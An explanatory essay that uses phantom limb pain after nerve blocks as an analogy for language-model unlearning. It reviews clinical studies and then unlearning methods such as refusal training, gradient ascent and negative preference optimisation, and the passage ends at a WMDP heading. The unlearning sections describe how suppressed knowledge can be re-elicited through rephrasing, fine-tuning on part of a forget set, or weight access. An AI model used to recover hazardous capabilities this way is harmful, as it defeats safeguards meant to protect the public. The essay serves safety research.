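# Phantom Pain After Nerve Block as a Model for Machine Unlearning That Leaves Capabilities Behind

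## The comparison and the ideas it needs

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability, without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it when a language model has learned something it should not have, such as a person's private details or how to grow a dangerous virus. Phantom limb pain is pain that an amputee feels in the missing limb. *Pain without presence* (Wu, Saini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the French barber-surgeon Ambroise Paré recorded it in 1551 among soldiers with battlefield amputations. Its origin is still disputed. In both cases, someone intervenes at one point in a long chain, observes what comes out at the end, and has to infer what the rest of the chain still contains.

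In the medical case, the intervention is a peripheral nerve block, in which local anaesthetic is placed around a nerve or a plexus (a network where the nerves of a limb join and regroup) to stop its signals from travelling towards the spinal cord. If the stump were generating the phantom pain, the pain should stop for as long as the block lasts. Often it continues, which suggests that its source lies on the brain's side of the block. Vaso, Adahan and colleagues (2014), in *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain*, report that most investigators gave up on explanations in the peripheral nerves for this reason. But the reasoning requires a complete block, which is hard to achieve. *Reaffirming the link between chronic phantom limb pain and maintained missing hand representation* points out that C-fibres, the thin fibres that carry slow, diffuse pain, are difficult to silence fully.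 Even a complete block shows only which side the source is on, and the brain's side includes a good deal of the nervous system.

When a language model that used to answer questions about growing the virus no longer does so after unlearning, the knowledge of virology may be gone, or it may only be blocked from reaching the output. In the second case the model has a residual capability, which ordinary tests no longer show but which remains in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The patient's report of pain reveals that a source of the pain survives, but an unlearned model's failure to answer doesn't show whether the knowledge survives. Anyone who suspects that it does has to look for it, usually by re-elicitation, which means trying to make the capability show again without reteaching it.

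### The route from skin to cortex

The pain signal from a pinprick in the foot normally passes along three nerve cells in a row before it reaches the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* describes this textbook route. The first cell detects heat, pressure or irritant chemicals at its ending in the skin, and its long fibre, the axon, runs up the leg inside a peripheral nerve. Its cell body is far from the foot, in a dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of sensory cell bodies beside the spinal cord. There is one ganglion on each side at every level of the spine. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, a ganglion is about the size of a tiny peanut, and one that serves a limb can contain 15,000 neurons. Each neuron has a single axon that splits at a T-junction, with one branch going out to the skin and the other into the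 spinal cord.

Inside the spinal cord, the first cell passes its signal to a second in the dorsal horn, the region that receives sensory input. The second cell's axon crosses to the other side of the cord and runs up to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. A third cell carries the signal to the primary somatosensory cortex, which contains a map of the body. This pathway is a simplification, since tracing studies in primates have also found a route from the thalamus to the insula, a buried fold of cortex.

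Amputation cuts this chain near its beginning. It severs the outer branch of the first cell's axon and removes the skin that the branch served. The rest of the nerve, the ganglion, the branch into the cord, and the pathways further up that once processed signals from the foot all remain, but they change. The cut fibres sprout, and if they have nothing to reconnect with, they can form a neuroma, a disordered knot of nerve tissue that may fire without a stimulus. Satala, Onofrei and colleagues (2026), in *From Amputation to Persistent Pain*, describe long-lasting shifts in gene and protein expression in injured sensory nerves, and further changes in the cord and brain. They caution that much of this evidence comes from animals with other nerve injuries and has yet to be confirmed in amputees.

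A nerve block temporarily stops impulses at one place on their route. Nerve impulses depend on sodium flowing into the fibre through channels in its membrane, and *The Safety of Peripheral Nerve Blocks* explains that local anaesthetics block those channels. An injection around the sciatic nerve in the thigh stops impulses that begin further down the leg but not those that begin further up. The dorsal root ganglion is further up, and its cells can start firing on their own after an injury. Vaso and colleagues note that the usual blocks do not stop this firing. "Beyond the block" therefore includes the ganglion and the spinal cord as well as the brain.

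### What counts as phantom pain

*Postamputation Pain* (2014), from the International Association for the Study of Pain, defines phantom limb pain as pain that a person perceives as arising in the missing limb. Pain in the remaining part of the limb is called stump pain or, more recently, "residual limb pain", the term used in *Phantom pain*, a clinical reference article from the American Academy of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation (AAPM&R). Phantom sensation is any painless feeling of the missing limb, such as a sense of its length or position.

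Nearly all amputees have phantom sensations. The International Association for the Study of Pain estimates that about 70% have phantom pain, with severe pain in 5 to 15% of patients, while Wu and colleagues give 64%. The pain tends to come in attacks, often starts within a week of the amputation, and is usually felt in the missing toes or fingers.

Stump pain and phantom pain can occur in the same person, which makes the result of a nerve block easy to misread. A patient whose stump has gone numb may honestly report less pain even though the phantom hurts as much as before. Both kinds of pain are also defined by where the person feels them, which may not be where they begin. For example, pressing on a neuroma in the stump can cause pain in the missing foot. The label "phantom" therefore doesn't identify the source of the pain, and investigators have to find it by intervening on the pathway.

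### The route from text to output

A language model's basic job is to predict the next piece of text. The software splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer draws in information from the other tokens in the text, does some further computation, and adds the result to what was already there. In symbols, if h stands for the lists at some stage, layer k computes

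h_k = h_(k−1) + f_k(h_(k−1)),

where f_k is whatever function that layer has learned. After the last layer, a final step turns the numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the process again.

An input's internal representation is the pattern of activity it produces in the intermediate layers. Given the words "The Great Fire of London began in", the numbers at the last word can carry information about the city, the century and the kind of answer that should follow, as well as the word "in" itself. Because of the addition in the formula, an early layer can add information to the representation, and a later layer can cancel it or steer the output away from it. This matters for unlearning because someone who reads only the output would not see that the information was present in the intermediate layers.

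A large model has billions of weights, which determine what each layer does. Training starts them at random values, then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training, a conversation produces new internal representations at every step but doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the existing weights and uses far fewer examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and most unlearning methods are a form of it.

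The model's ability to give the date of the Great Fire comes from many weights acting together, so an engineer can't look up an entry for the fire and delete it. Those weights also help with other things.

### What it means to unlearn

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the strictest definition of unlearning. It divides the training data D into a forget set F, a precisely specified part that the model should lose, and a retain set, the rest of D, on which the model should keep its performance. Unlearning is exact if applying the procedure to the original model gives the same result as training a new model on the retain set alone.

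Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give two different models, and the definition has to compare distributions. The range of models that unlearning might produce, with their probabilities, must match the range that retraining might produce. Large models rarely meet this standard. The approximate version asks only that the distance between the two distributions be no greater than some tolerance τ, and the distance can concern either the weights or the behaviour. One common form comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any single record. For every set S of possible outcomes it requires

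P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are close to zero, hardly any test could tell the unlearned model from the retrained one.

That retrained model is the never-trained reference, a comparable model trained without the forget set, and it shows what real absence looks like. Building one for a frontier model is usually far too expensive, so practical methods aim at a substitute. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) writes the usual substitute as a search for the weights θ that minimise

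L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ).

The first term penalises the model for still showing the material in the forget set, the second penalises it for getting worse on everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. The sum does not include the never-trained reference. If the first term scores only the model's answers, a model that has learned to withhold the information can reach the same total as one that has lost it.

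Much of the field also uses the word "unlearning" for goals that don't come with a list of documents to delete. Someone who wants a model to forget bomb-making has to decide how much ordinary chemistry to remove too. Even a single fact has unclear boundaries. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. They would keep "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a specified dataset and find other names for the rest. They are right that the looser usage makes a paper's claims less clear, but it is now established and covers the cases that worry safety researchers most. *ConceptGuard* (2026) explains the motive. Developers can only partly filter hazardous knowledge out of web-scale training data, and attackers can get around a model's trained refusals, so it would be better if the model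 did not have the capability.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose a developer wants a model to unlearn the date the Great Fire of London began, 2 September 1666. The developer tries two unlearning procedures, and both resulting models pass a test made up of obvious questions because neither gives the date when asked directly. The first procedure has only suppressed the date, which is still in the weights but harder to get out. The model may still give the right answer if asked in Welsh, or if asked how many years the fire came after the execution of Charles I in 1649. The second procedure has removed the date, so the weights no longer depend on it and no rephrasing can retrieve it.

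Removal is harder to define than the example suggests. Samuel Pepys described the fire in a dated diary, so a model trained on the diary could work out the year without having seen it in a history book. A never-trained reference model could do the same if the diary stayed in its training data. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model should then be able to answer too. A developer who still wants the model not to answer is asking for suppression as well as removal.

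*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a level between behavioural suppression and true forgetting, where the forget set's influence on the internal representations is weaker but has not vanished. At the opposite extreme from true forgetting, a procedure may leave the old knowledge intact and add to it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses the term "spurious unlearning neurons" for units that acquire new knowledge that keeps the old from showing.

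### Who can reach the weights

Suppression may be good enough when a company hosts the model and users only exchange text with it. The company can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. The filters do not change the weights, so they do not remove a suppressed capability, but anyone trying to extract it has to get past them as well. Yoon and colleagues grant that reliable non-disclosure is often sufficient if the aim is only to control the model's output.

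Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can run the model without its filters, read its internal representations and fine-tune it however they like, and the company cannot recall the copies. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* relates its levels to this difference in access. Behavioural suppression holds against people who can only send ordinary prompts, while true forgetting, still an open problem for large models, would hold against people who have the weights. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the appeal of true forgetting. If the capability is absent, nobody can elicit it, and a developer can argue that the model is safe because it is unable to do the harm, even if its intentions are in doubt.

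Some companies keep a model's weights private but let customers upload examples, then fine-tune the model on them and host the result. Customers can therefore change weights they never see, which is a problem if the suppression is only a small effect of recent training that leaves the knowledge intact. *Erase or Hide?* describes a threat in which someone fine-tunes the model on one part of the forget set and recovers other parts that were never in the fine-tuning data. For example, fine-tuning on a handful of other dates might recover a suppressed date for the Great Fire, whereas a customer would have to supply that date, or something that implies it, to a model that really lacks it.

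## Why phantom pain can continue after a nerve block

Doctors sometimes use a nerve block to locate the source of pain rather than to treat it. With phantom pain, the result depends on the patient and the injection site.

Birbaumer and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of regional anesthesia on phantom limb pain are mirrored in changes in cortical reorganization*, numbed the brachial plexus, which serves the arm, in ten amputees, six of whom had phantom pain. Three of the six lost nearly all their pain while the anaesthetic was working, an average fall of 3.8 points on an eleven-point scale, but the other three were still in pain.

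The researchers also examined the body map in each person's primary somatosensory cortex before and during the block. In this map, the face lies beside the hand. After an arm amputation, the spot that responds to a touch on the face can appear closer to the missing hand's territory, which is called remapping or cortical reorganisation. The remapping disappeared in the three people whose pain went away, with an average change of 19.8 mm, compared with 1.6 mm in the three whose pain continued. The maps of the pain-free amputees also stayed in place.

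An injection far from the brain had therefore changed the brain's map while the local anaesthetic was still working. New nerve connections don't grow that fast, so signals from the severed nerves had probably been maintaining the earlier remapping. Birbaumer and colleagues thought this remapping might be causing the pain. Vaso and colleagues favour the explanation that stray signals from the damaged nerves cause both.

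The continued pain in the other three people is harder to explain. Their maps should have stayed the same if the anaesthetic had missed part of the plexus and let signals through. But the same would happen if the signals came from the dorsal root ganglia, on the brain's side of the injection, or if neither the pain nor the map depended on the nerves any longer. With three people in each group, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Even the fall in pain is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

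### Moving the injection to the ganglion

Earlier recordings had given some reason to suspect the ganglion. Nyström and Hagbarth, in *Microelectrode recordings from transected nerves in amputees with phantom limb pain*, put fine electrodes into the severed nerves of two amputees and found fibres firing without any stimulus. Tapping the neuromas in the stump produced extra bursts and made the phantom pain worse. Injecting the neuromas with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, abolished those bursts. But as Vaso and colleagues point out, the background firing continued, so it probably came from somewhere else.

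Vaso and colleagues tested the ganglion directly by treating 31 leg amputees at two centres, one in Tirana, Albania, and the other near Tel Aviv, Israel. All had phantom pain that interfered with daily life. The team excluded anyone with severe stump pain and made sure participants could tell a sensation in the phantom limb from one in the stump.

Eleven of the Tirana patients had a spinal block, an injection into the fluid around the nerve roots in the lower back. Phantom pain disappeared in all 11, usually within 5 to 10 minutes. In most of them, it began to return after two or three hours, as they regained movement in their legs. The part of the spinal cord that serves the legs was more than 12 cm above the needle, so the drug should have blocked input to the cord with little effect on the cord itself. If the cord or the brain had been generating the pain without that input, the pain should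 have continued. In rare case reports, a spinal block temporarily brought back dormant phantom pain, which Vaso and colleagues attribute to irritation from the injection.

A spinal block stops signals from both the ganglia and the stump, so it can't show which of them matters. The team then used a CT scanner to guide a needle into the foramen, the gap between two vertebrae where a ganglion sits, and injected 2 ml of lidocaine around the ganglion. Thirteen Tirana patients had this treatment, including eight who had already had the spinal block. Their pain averaged 7.3 out of 10 beforehand. Eleven lost it completely, and the other two estimated reductions of 60% and 90%. Injecting around one ganglion was usually enough, even though at least three serve the leg. The team had chosen the first ganglion to match the painful part of the phantom, which was often only part of the foot, but they accept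 that some lidocaine may have spread to a neighboring ganglion.

Expectation can relieve pain, so the team included placebo controls in each procedure. Sometimes the doctor announced an injection without giving one, or promised relief that didn't follow. Every patient also received at least two injections that couldn't numb anything, one of saline and one of the contrast fluid used for scans. The team usually injected the lidocaine without announcing it. One patient, a 57-year-old man from Kosovo, had lost a foot to a land mine 11 years earlier and felt his phantom big toe as tightly bound, with a pain of 5 to 6 out of 10. A pretend injection, the saline and the contrast fluid changed nothing. Within two minutes of the unannounced lidocaine, he volunteered that the tightness had almost gone. He still felt his other phantom toes, which didn't hurt, until the team numbed the next ganglion up.

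The control injections almost never changed participants' phantom pain or painless phantom sensations. One woman reported an 80% drop in her painless sensations after saline, but her pain stayed the same until she received lidocaine.

One man had lost both legs and had pain in both phantoms. Lidocaine injected at a ganglion on his right ended the pain only on that side. A week later, an injection on the left ended the pain only on the left. If the drug had worked through the bloodstream or by spreading up to the spinal cord, both phantoms should have stopped hurting each time. A placebo response is harder to rule out in his case, since he presumably knew which side was being injected, but the decoys make it unlikely.

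Full-strength lidocaine at the ganglion also blocks signals passing through from the stump, so these results are consistent with a source in either place. A weaker dose can help tell the two apart. Stopping an impulse that is already travelling along a fibre takes a high concentration, typically a 2% solution, while keeping a ganglion cell from starting one takes a concentration thousands of times lower. At 0.3%, the drug should silence the ganglion but let signals from the stump through. The Israeli centre gave this dose to 15 amputees. Ten lost their phantom pain completely, four reported reductions of 75 to 95%, and one estimated a 50% reduction. Their stumps didn't go numb and they could walk on their prostheses moments later, which Vaso and colleagues take as evidence that the nerves were still conducting.

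Being able to walk and feel touch may not be enough to show that a person's thin pain fibres are still conducting. Dilute epidurals, for example, can relieve labour pain while still letting women move their legs. Tapping the neuromas would have been a better check, but the paper reports no results of such a test for this group. The Israeli injections also contained a steroid, and the study had no separate saline injection for comparison. The evidence that the pain depends on signals from the ganglion rather than the stump is therefore weaker than the evidence that it depends on signals from one or the other.

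The team also gave two of the Tirana patients an ordinary nerve block, femoral in one and sciatic in the other. Their background phantom pain didn't change, which would make sense if the pain started in the ganglion. But two patients is a very small sample, and each had only one of the leg's two main nerves numbed. Most sensation from the foot travels in the sciatic nerve, so the femoral block may have missed the nerve involved in the pain.

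Vaso and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not a proper placebo-controlled trial. No group received only placebo injections, and the staff knew which syringe held the lidocaine, so they could have unintentionally given patients cues. The follow-up was also short. Three patients who received repeated doses through a catheter beside the ganglion stayed free of phantom pain while the doses continued, for up to 12 days, but the team did not systematically track the other patients after they went home.

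### Six days of anaesthetic

In a much larger trial, the ordinary nerve block looked more effective than it did in those two patients. Ilfeld, Khatibi and colleagues (2021), in *Ambulatory continuous peripheral nerve blocks to treat postamputation phantom limb pain*, enrolled 144 people with established phantom pain after the loss of an arm or a leg. Doctors used ultrasound to place thin catheters beside the nerves, using one below the collarbone for an arm and two, at the femoral and sciatic nerves, for a leg. They then gave everyone 2% lidocaine to check the catheters' placement. Twenty minutes later, the median phantom pain score had fallen from 5 to 0, although about a quarter of the patients still scored 2 or more.

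This fall was measured without a control group. The patients knew they were getting an anaesthetic, and they had also received a sedative and the opioid fentanyl to make the procedure comfortable. Veeva's trial listing, *Postamputation pain peripheral mechanisms*, describes a smaller double-blind study in which 12 amputees each received a lidocaine nerve block and, as a control, a saline one. The study was part of Nina Stockfleth Buch's doctoral project, and Aarhus University (2019) reports that it showed a lidocaine block can reduce phantom pain.

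If the ganglion is the main source of the pain, it's odd that a block further out works so well. Some of these patients may have had pain that came mainly from the stump. Or the drug may have reached the ganglia through the blood. One leg amputee received 40 ml of 2% lidocaine, or 800 mg, which is 20 times the largest dose that Vaso and colleagues injected at a single ganglion. Very little is needed to stop ganglion cells from starting impulses, so a dose that large might do it from a distance, though neither study tested this.

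The randomised part of the trial began after the lidocaine. Participants went home with a small pump that delivered either ropivacaine, a longer-acting anaesthetic, or saline through their catheters for six days. Neither they nor the staff knew which. The main outcome was average phantom pain four weeks after the start, about three weeks after the infusion had ended. Both groups started from a median of 5, and pain fell to 3.0 in the ropivacaine group and 4.5 in the saline group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the benefit was 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.2). This average effect is modest and smaller than the 1.7 points Ilfeld and colleagues had planned the trial around. A change of about 1.7 points is where individual patients describe themselves as much improved.

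The blinding was imperfect. About half of the saline group guessed they had probably or definitely received placebo, compared with about a quarter of the ropivacaine group. Ilfeld and colleagues consider this unsurprising when a treatment works, but people who suspect they had the placebo may also rate their pain higher. After the four-week measurement, participants could ask for the other treatment, and 65 did, so the later results compare partly self-selected groups. Among those who didn't switch, the median fall in pain at six months was 3.0 points after ropivacaine and 1.5 after saline. By 12 months there was little difference. *Systematic review of the effectiveness of local anaesthetics* started from 357 publications and found no other trial in established phantom pain that met its criteria, so the evidence depends heavily on this trial.

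Ilfeld and colleagues conclude that abnormal signals from the periphery often maintain phantom pain. Their result counts heavily against a purely central source as the general explanation, because numbing a nerve in the leg for six days should make no difference to pain that the brain produces entirely on its own. A purely peripheral source doesn't fit the result very well either. The damaged nerves could start firing again once the ropivacaine wore off, yet the patients who had received it still had less pain three weeks later, so some change had outlasted the drug. Ilfeld and colleagues designed the trial around the idea that signals from the nerves keep the cortex in a disturbed state, and that a long interruption gives it time to recover. The nerves themselves may also have become less excitable. The trial measured pain and daily functioning, and neither can show which of these changes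 happened.

### Pain and phantoms without input from the limb

The case for a central source, in the spinal cord or brain, starts with people who have no working connection between limb and brain. Melzack (1990) notes that paraplegics with a complete break of the spinal cord can still have a vivid phantom of the body below it. According to Scientific American's *Phantom Limbs*, some of them feel their legs cycling continuously until they are painfully tired, while their real legs lie still on the bed. No signal from the legs, or from the ganglia that serve them, can cross such a break.

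In *Phantom body pain in paraplegics*, Melzack and Loeser (1978) used cases like these to argue for a central "pattern generating mechanism", in which nerve cells in the cord or brain can themselves produce the activity that a person feels as pain. Avulsion of the brachial plexus, an injury that tears the arm's nerve roots out of the spinal cord, also supports this view. The ganglia can no longer send signals to the cord, yet the numb arm is often extremely painful.

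These cases are good evidence that pain can arise without input from the place where a person feels it. They are weaker evidence about amputees, because a broken cord or a torn root damages the central nervous system directly and a leg amputation does not. It can also be hard to establish that a break in the cord is complete, and damaged roots at its upper edge may still send signals to the brain.

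Some people born without a limb also feel a phantom of it, though they have no memory of the limb and never had its nerves cut in surgery. Melzack attributes phantoms to the "neuromatrix", a widespread brain network that exists from birth, gives people the sense of having a body, and changes with experience. But phantoms in people born without the limb are mostly painless, so the brain may be able to produce the feeling of a limb without being able to produce the pain.

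The same distinction matters when a nerve block creates a phantom in someone whose limbs are intact. In *Exploring phantom phenomena following brachial plexus block in intact limbs*, Pettersen, Valle and colleagues (2025) questioned 14 people who were having hand or arm surgery under a brachial plexus block. Thirteen felt a phantom, usually within 20 to 40 minutes of the injection. Nine felt the phantom's elbow bent at a right angle, even when the real arm lay straight on the operating table. Some could move the phantom, and some felt it as shorter than the real arm, as amputees often do.

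Only one of the 14 had phantom pain, a stabbing feeling in the thumb that lasted about ten minutes and reached 4 out of 10. A sudden loss of signals from the arm is evidently enough to produce a phantom, but rarely a painful one within a few hours. But the effects can last longer than the anaesthetic. Russell and Tsao (2018), in *Phantom Sensations Following Brachial Plexus Nerve Block*, describe a 54-year-old woman who felt her fingers frozen in a stacked position for about 69 hours after the block had worn off. They suggest that her cortex was slow to recover from the interruption.

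Spinal anaesthesia can give phantom legs to people whose legs are intact, including women in labour. But when Vaso and colleagues gave it to 11 amputees in Tirana, it removed phantoms, and all but one lost their painless sensations as well as their pain. A spinal block removes input from the ganglia. If phantoms depended on that input, that would explain why the block removed the amputees' phantoms but not why it can create new ones, and the loss of input would explain only the new ones. Phantoms may have more than one cause, and the cause in a newly numbed leg may differ from the cause in a ten-year-old stump.

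### The dispute over remapping

The best-known central theory attributes phantom pain to remapping in the cortex. Much of its influence comes from a correlation reported by Flor, Elbert and colleagues (1995) in *Phantom-limb pain as a perceptual correlate of cortical reorganization following arm amputation*. They chose 13 arm amputees with widely varying amounts of phantom pain from a pool of 65. They applied light pressure to both sides of the lower face and to the thumb and little finger of the intact hand, and recorded the brain's magnetic responses. Since they couldn't touch the missing hand, they estimated its position on the cortical map by projecting the intact hand's position onto the other side of the brain. They then measured how far the response to the face had moved towards that position.

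The average shift was 0.43 cm in the five people without phantom pain and 2.05 cm in the eight people with it. Across all 13, the shift correlated strongly with the intensity of the pain (r = 0.93). Stump pain and painless phantom sensations were not significantly related to the shift. Flor and colleagues suggested that phantom pain may be a consequence of remapping, though they allowed that peripheral mechanisms contribute too.

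A correlation can't show whether the pain or the remapping came first, and damaged nerves that fire more could increase both. Vaso and colleagues add that even direct electrical stimulation of this part of the cortex doesn't hurt, so it's unclear why signals from the face spreading into it should. The correlation has also not held up consistently. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) found that phantom pain was independent of remapping. *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex* found that the lips' representation had shifted into the missing hand's territory in people born with one hand, but found no significant shift in amputees.

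All of these studies compared amputees with other people, or one side of the brain with the other, so none could show what an amputee's own map had looked like before surgery. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* by recruiting people who were due to have an arm amputated. They recruited 18 candidates over seven years, but only three completed the study. Each of the three had two brain scans before the amputation and further scans three and six months afterwards. One returned for another scan after a year and a half, and another after five years. Sixteen people with intact arms had scans over a similar period for comparison.

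In the scanner, the participants moved individual fingers, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After surgery, they tried to move their phantom fingers instead. All three felt the fingers move, and muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted as they tried. Attempting a movement also produced activity that imagining it did not.

The maps barely changed. At six months, the centre of the hand's activity had moved no more than it had in the comparison group. Using scans made before surgery, the researchers also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns, to identify which finger a person was moving. They tested it on phantom movements at each person's last scan. It was right 90% of the time for the first participant, 67% for the second after five years, and 89% for the third, all well above chance. The lips' activity had not spread into the hand's area in any of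 them. The maps showed small signs that the fingers had become less distinct from one another, but the basic layout remained. A separate group of 26 people, who had lost an arm 23.5 years earlier on average, had similar maps of the phantom hand and the lips.

Schone and colleagues attribute much of the earlier evidence for remapping to a flawed method. Researchers used to touch the remaining body parts and assign each patch of cortex to whichever part produced the strongest response. A missing hand can't be touched, so the parts mapped next to it appear to take over its cortex even if nothing has moved. This criticism applies better to the classic monkey experiments than to the work of Flor and colleagues, who measured where the response to the face itself was centred. But Schone and colleagues made a comparable measurement with lip movements and found no unusual shift.

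Askham (2025), in *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*, reports objections from Ben Godde, a neuroscientist not involved in the study. Godde argues that movement and touch may produce different maps, so a map that is stable during movement doesn't rule out changes in the response to touch. He also suggests that the participants' limb problems might have altered their maps before the first scan. Tamar Makin, who led the study, replies that moving the lips also activates touch receptors, and that the lip map still didn't shift. This answers the first objection for the lips but not for the hand, because no one can touch a phantom finger. On the second objection, the hand's activity before surgery looked normal compared with that of the comparison group, although one participant's finger patterns were less distinct than usual.

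Three participants are too few to test whether pain and remapping are correlated. But if the face doesn't take over the hand's territory in adults, the takeover can't cause their phantom pain. That weakens the remapping theory but doesn't rule out a role for the brain. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* (Makin and Flor, 2020), a review by leading researchers from the two sides of the dispute, notes that brain activity during phantom hand movements also correlates with phantom pain. The brain's map of the hand persists after amputation, much as a capability might persist after an attempt to unlearn it, but the surviving map doesn't necessarily produce the pain.

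### What continuing pain can show

Phantom pain may continue after a nerve block because the block is incomplete, so this is the first thing to check. The C-fibres may still be conducting even when the skin is numb, or the anaesthetic may have missed a nerve. Tapping a neuroma can test for this if it normally causes pain in the phantom. If it still does after the injection, signals are getting past the block.

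If pain continues despite a complete nerve block, a second block closer to the spinal cord can help narrow down the source. If the pain stops when a doctor numbs the ganglion, it probably depends on signals from there. Pain that continues even during a complete spinal block must come from the cord or the brain.

Relief after a block is also limited evidence of what caused the pain. When pain stops after a ganglion block, signals from the ganglion, or from the stump beyond it, were probably necessary for the pain at that moment, but they may not have been sufficient. After a nerve injury, cells in the spinal cord can become more sensitive and amplify incoming signals, so the same signals might cause no pain in someone else. An injection can even relieve pain when it is given somewhere unlikely to be the source. In *Phantom limb pain relief by contralateral myofascial injection with local anaesthetic*,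 a small double-blind study, researchers treated phantom pain in eight leg amputees by injecting anaesthetic into painful points in the muscles on the opposite, intact side.

Pain that continues after an ordinary nerve block therefore doesn't by itself show that the source is in the spinal cord or brain. The pain would also have to continue after a complete spinal block, and it didn't in the 11 amputees whom Vaso and colleagues tested that way.

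## Where unlearning methods act in a language model

The point along a nerve where an anaesthetist injects determines which signals the block can stop. A developer who wants to stop a language model from revealing something also has to choose where to intervene. The options range from the model's input and output text to the weights that hold what it learned.

### Filters and instructions

The outermost methods, such as the input and output filters a hosting company can run, don't change the model. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), also describes systems that compare each question with a store of forbidden material and, if something matches, add an instruction to keep that material confidential. A model asked about the Great Fire would then receive the question along with an instruction not to reveal the date. Other systems let the model score every possible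 next token, then block the ones that match a stored answer.

A model with weights θ gives a text y the probability P_θ(y | x) after a prompt x. Adding an instruction x₀ changes this probability to P_θ(y | x, x₀) but does not change the weights, so the date is still in them.

Instructions can also change a model's replies more than they change its output probabilities. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, tested several methods on TOFU, a benchmark built from 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. Turani and colleagues used a forgetting score that rises as the model gives less probability to the true answers. Two methods that work through the prompt scored between 0.00 and 0.09. An instruction to refuse,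 which the system added only when a question resembled the forgotten material, withheld the answers but left their probability largely unchanged, scoring 0.13 on one version of the task and 0.14 on another.

### Refusal training

Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines without an instruction. The developer collects questions about the forget set, pairs each with a reply such as "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model to give that reply. If ỹ stands for the replacement reply and E_F for an average over the forget set, the loss is

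L_refuse(θ) = −E_F[log P_θ(ỹ | x)].

The true answer doesn't appear in this formula, so its probability falls only because the refusal's probability rises. Training can succeed completely without changing the stored fact. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes such templated refusals as suppression without removal.

Studies of what fine-tuning does inside a model give some support to this view. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, review work comparing models before and after they become assistants, which found that the places where a model stores facts hardly move, while the internal directions associated with refusal change a lot. They also describe an experiment in which preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over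 another, made a model less toxic but left the components that promoted toxic language largely intact. Many small changes elsewhere had shifted the model's activity so that it bypassed those components.

Refusal can also spread beyond the material meant to be unlearned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that models trained to refuse also tended to give "I don't know" responses to commonsense questions.

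### Making the forget set improbable

Gradient ascent runs the training procedure in reverse on the forget set, so that each step makes that text less probable. On its own it soon ruins the model. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set, and minimises

L_GD(θ) = E_F[log P_θ(y | x)] − λ · E_R[log P_θ(y | x)],

where E_R is an average over the retain set. Lowering the first part makes the forget set's answers less probable. The second part has a minus sign, so lowering the total also means keeping the retain set's text probable, and λ again sets the balance.

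The first part can fall without limit. Cutting an answer's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the loss as much as cutting it from near certainty to 1 in 100. Training therefore keeps reducing the probability of answers that the model would already never give, and the damage spreads. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. When they tried to make a model forget 1% of the TOFU authors, gradient ascent reached its best result at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply, with or without the retain term. A developer could stop early, but the best stopping point varied between cases with no clear pattern.

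Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is their remedy. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, the loss is

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E_F[log(1 + r^β)].

At the start r is 1. As the answer becomes less probable, r approaches zero and so does the loss, which gives it the floor that gradient ascent lacks. The effect on each training step is to multiply the gradient-ascent update by a weight

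W = 2r^β / (r^β + 1).

This weight starts at 1 and, with β set to 1, falls to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundredth as probable as it was, so the example then has little effect on training. A smaller β makes the weight fall more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

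On TOFU, it is practical to train a reference model without data on the forgotten authors and use a statistical test to compare it with the unlearned model. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term passed this test and kept the model broadly useful. That model answered questions about forgotten authors fluently but with the wrong details, much as a model never trained on those authors might.

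That is better than gibberish or a blanket refusal, but the test compares only the probabilities the two models give to answers. NPO's training signal has the same limitation. Once the true answer is improbable enough, W is close to zero and the weights stop changing for that example, even if the intermediate layers still carry the information.

### WMDP and the meaning of 25%

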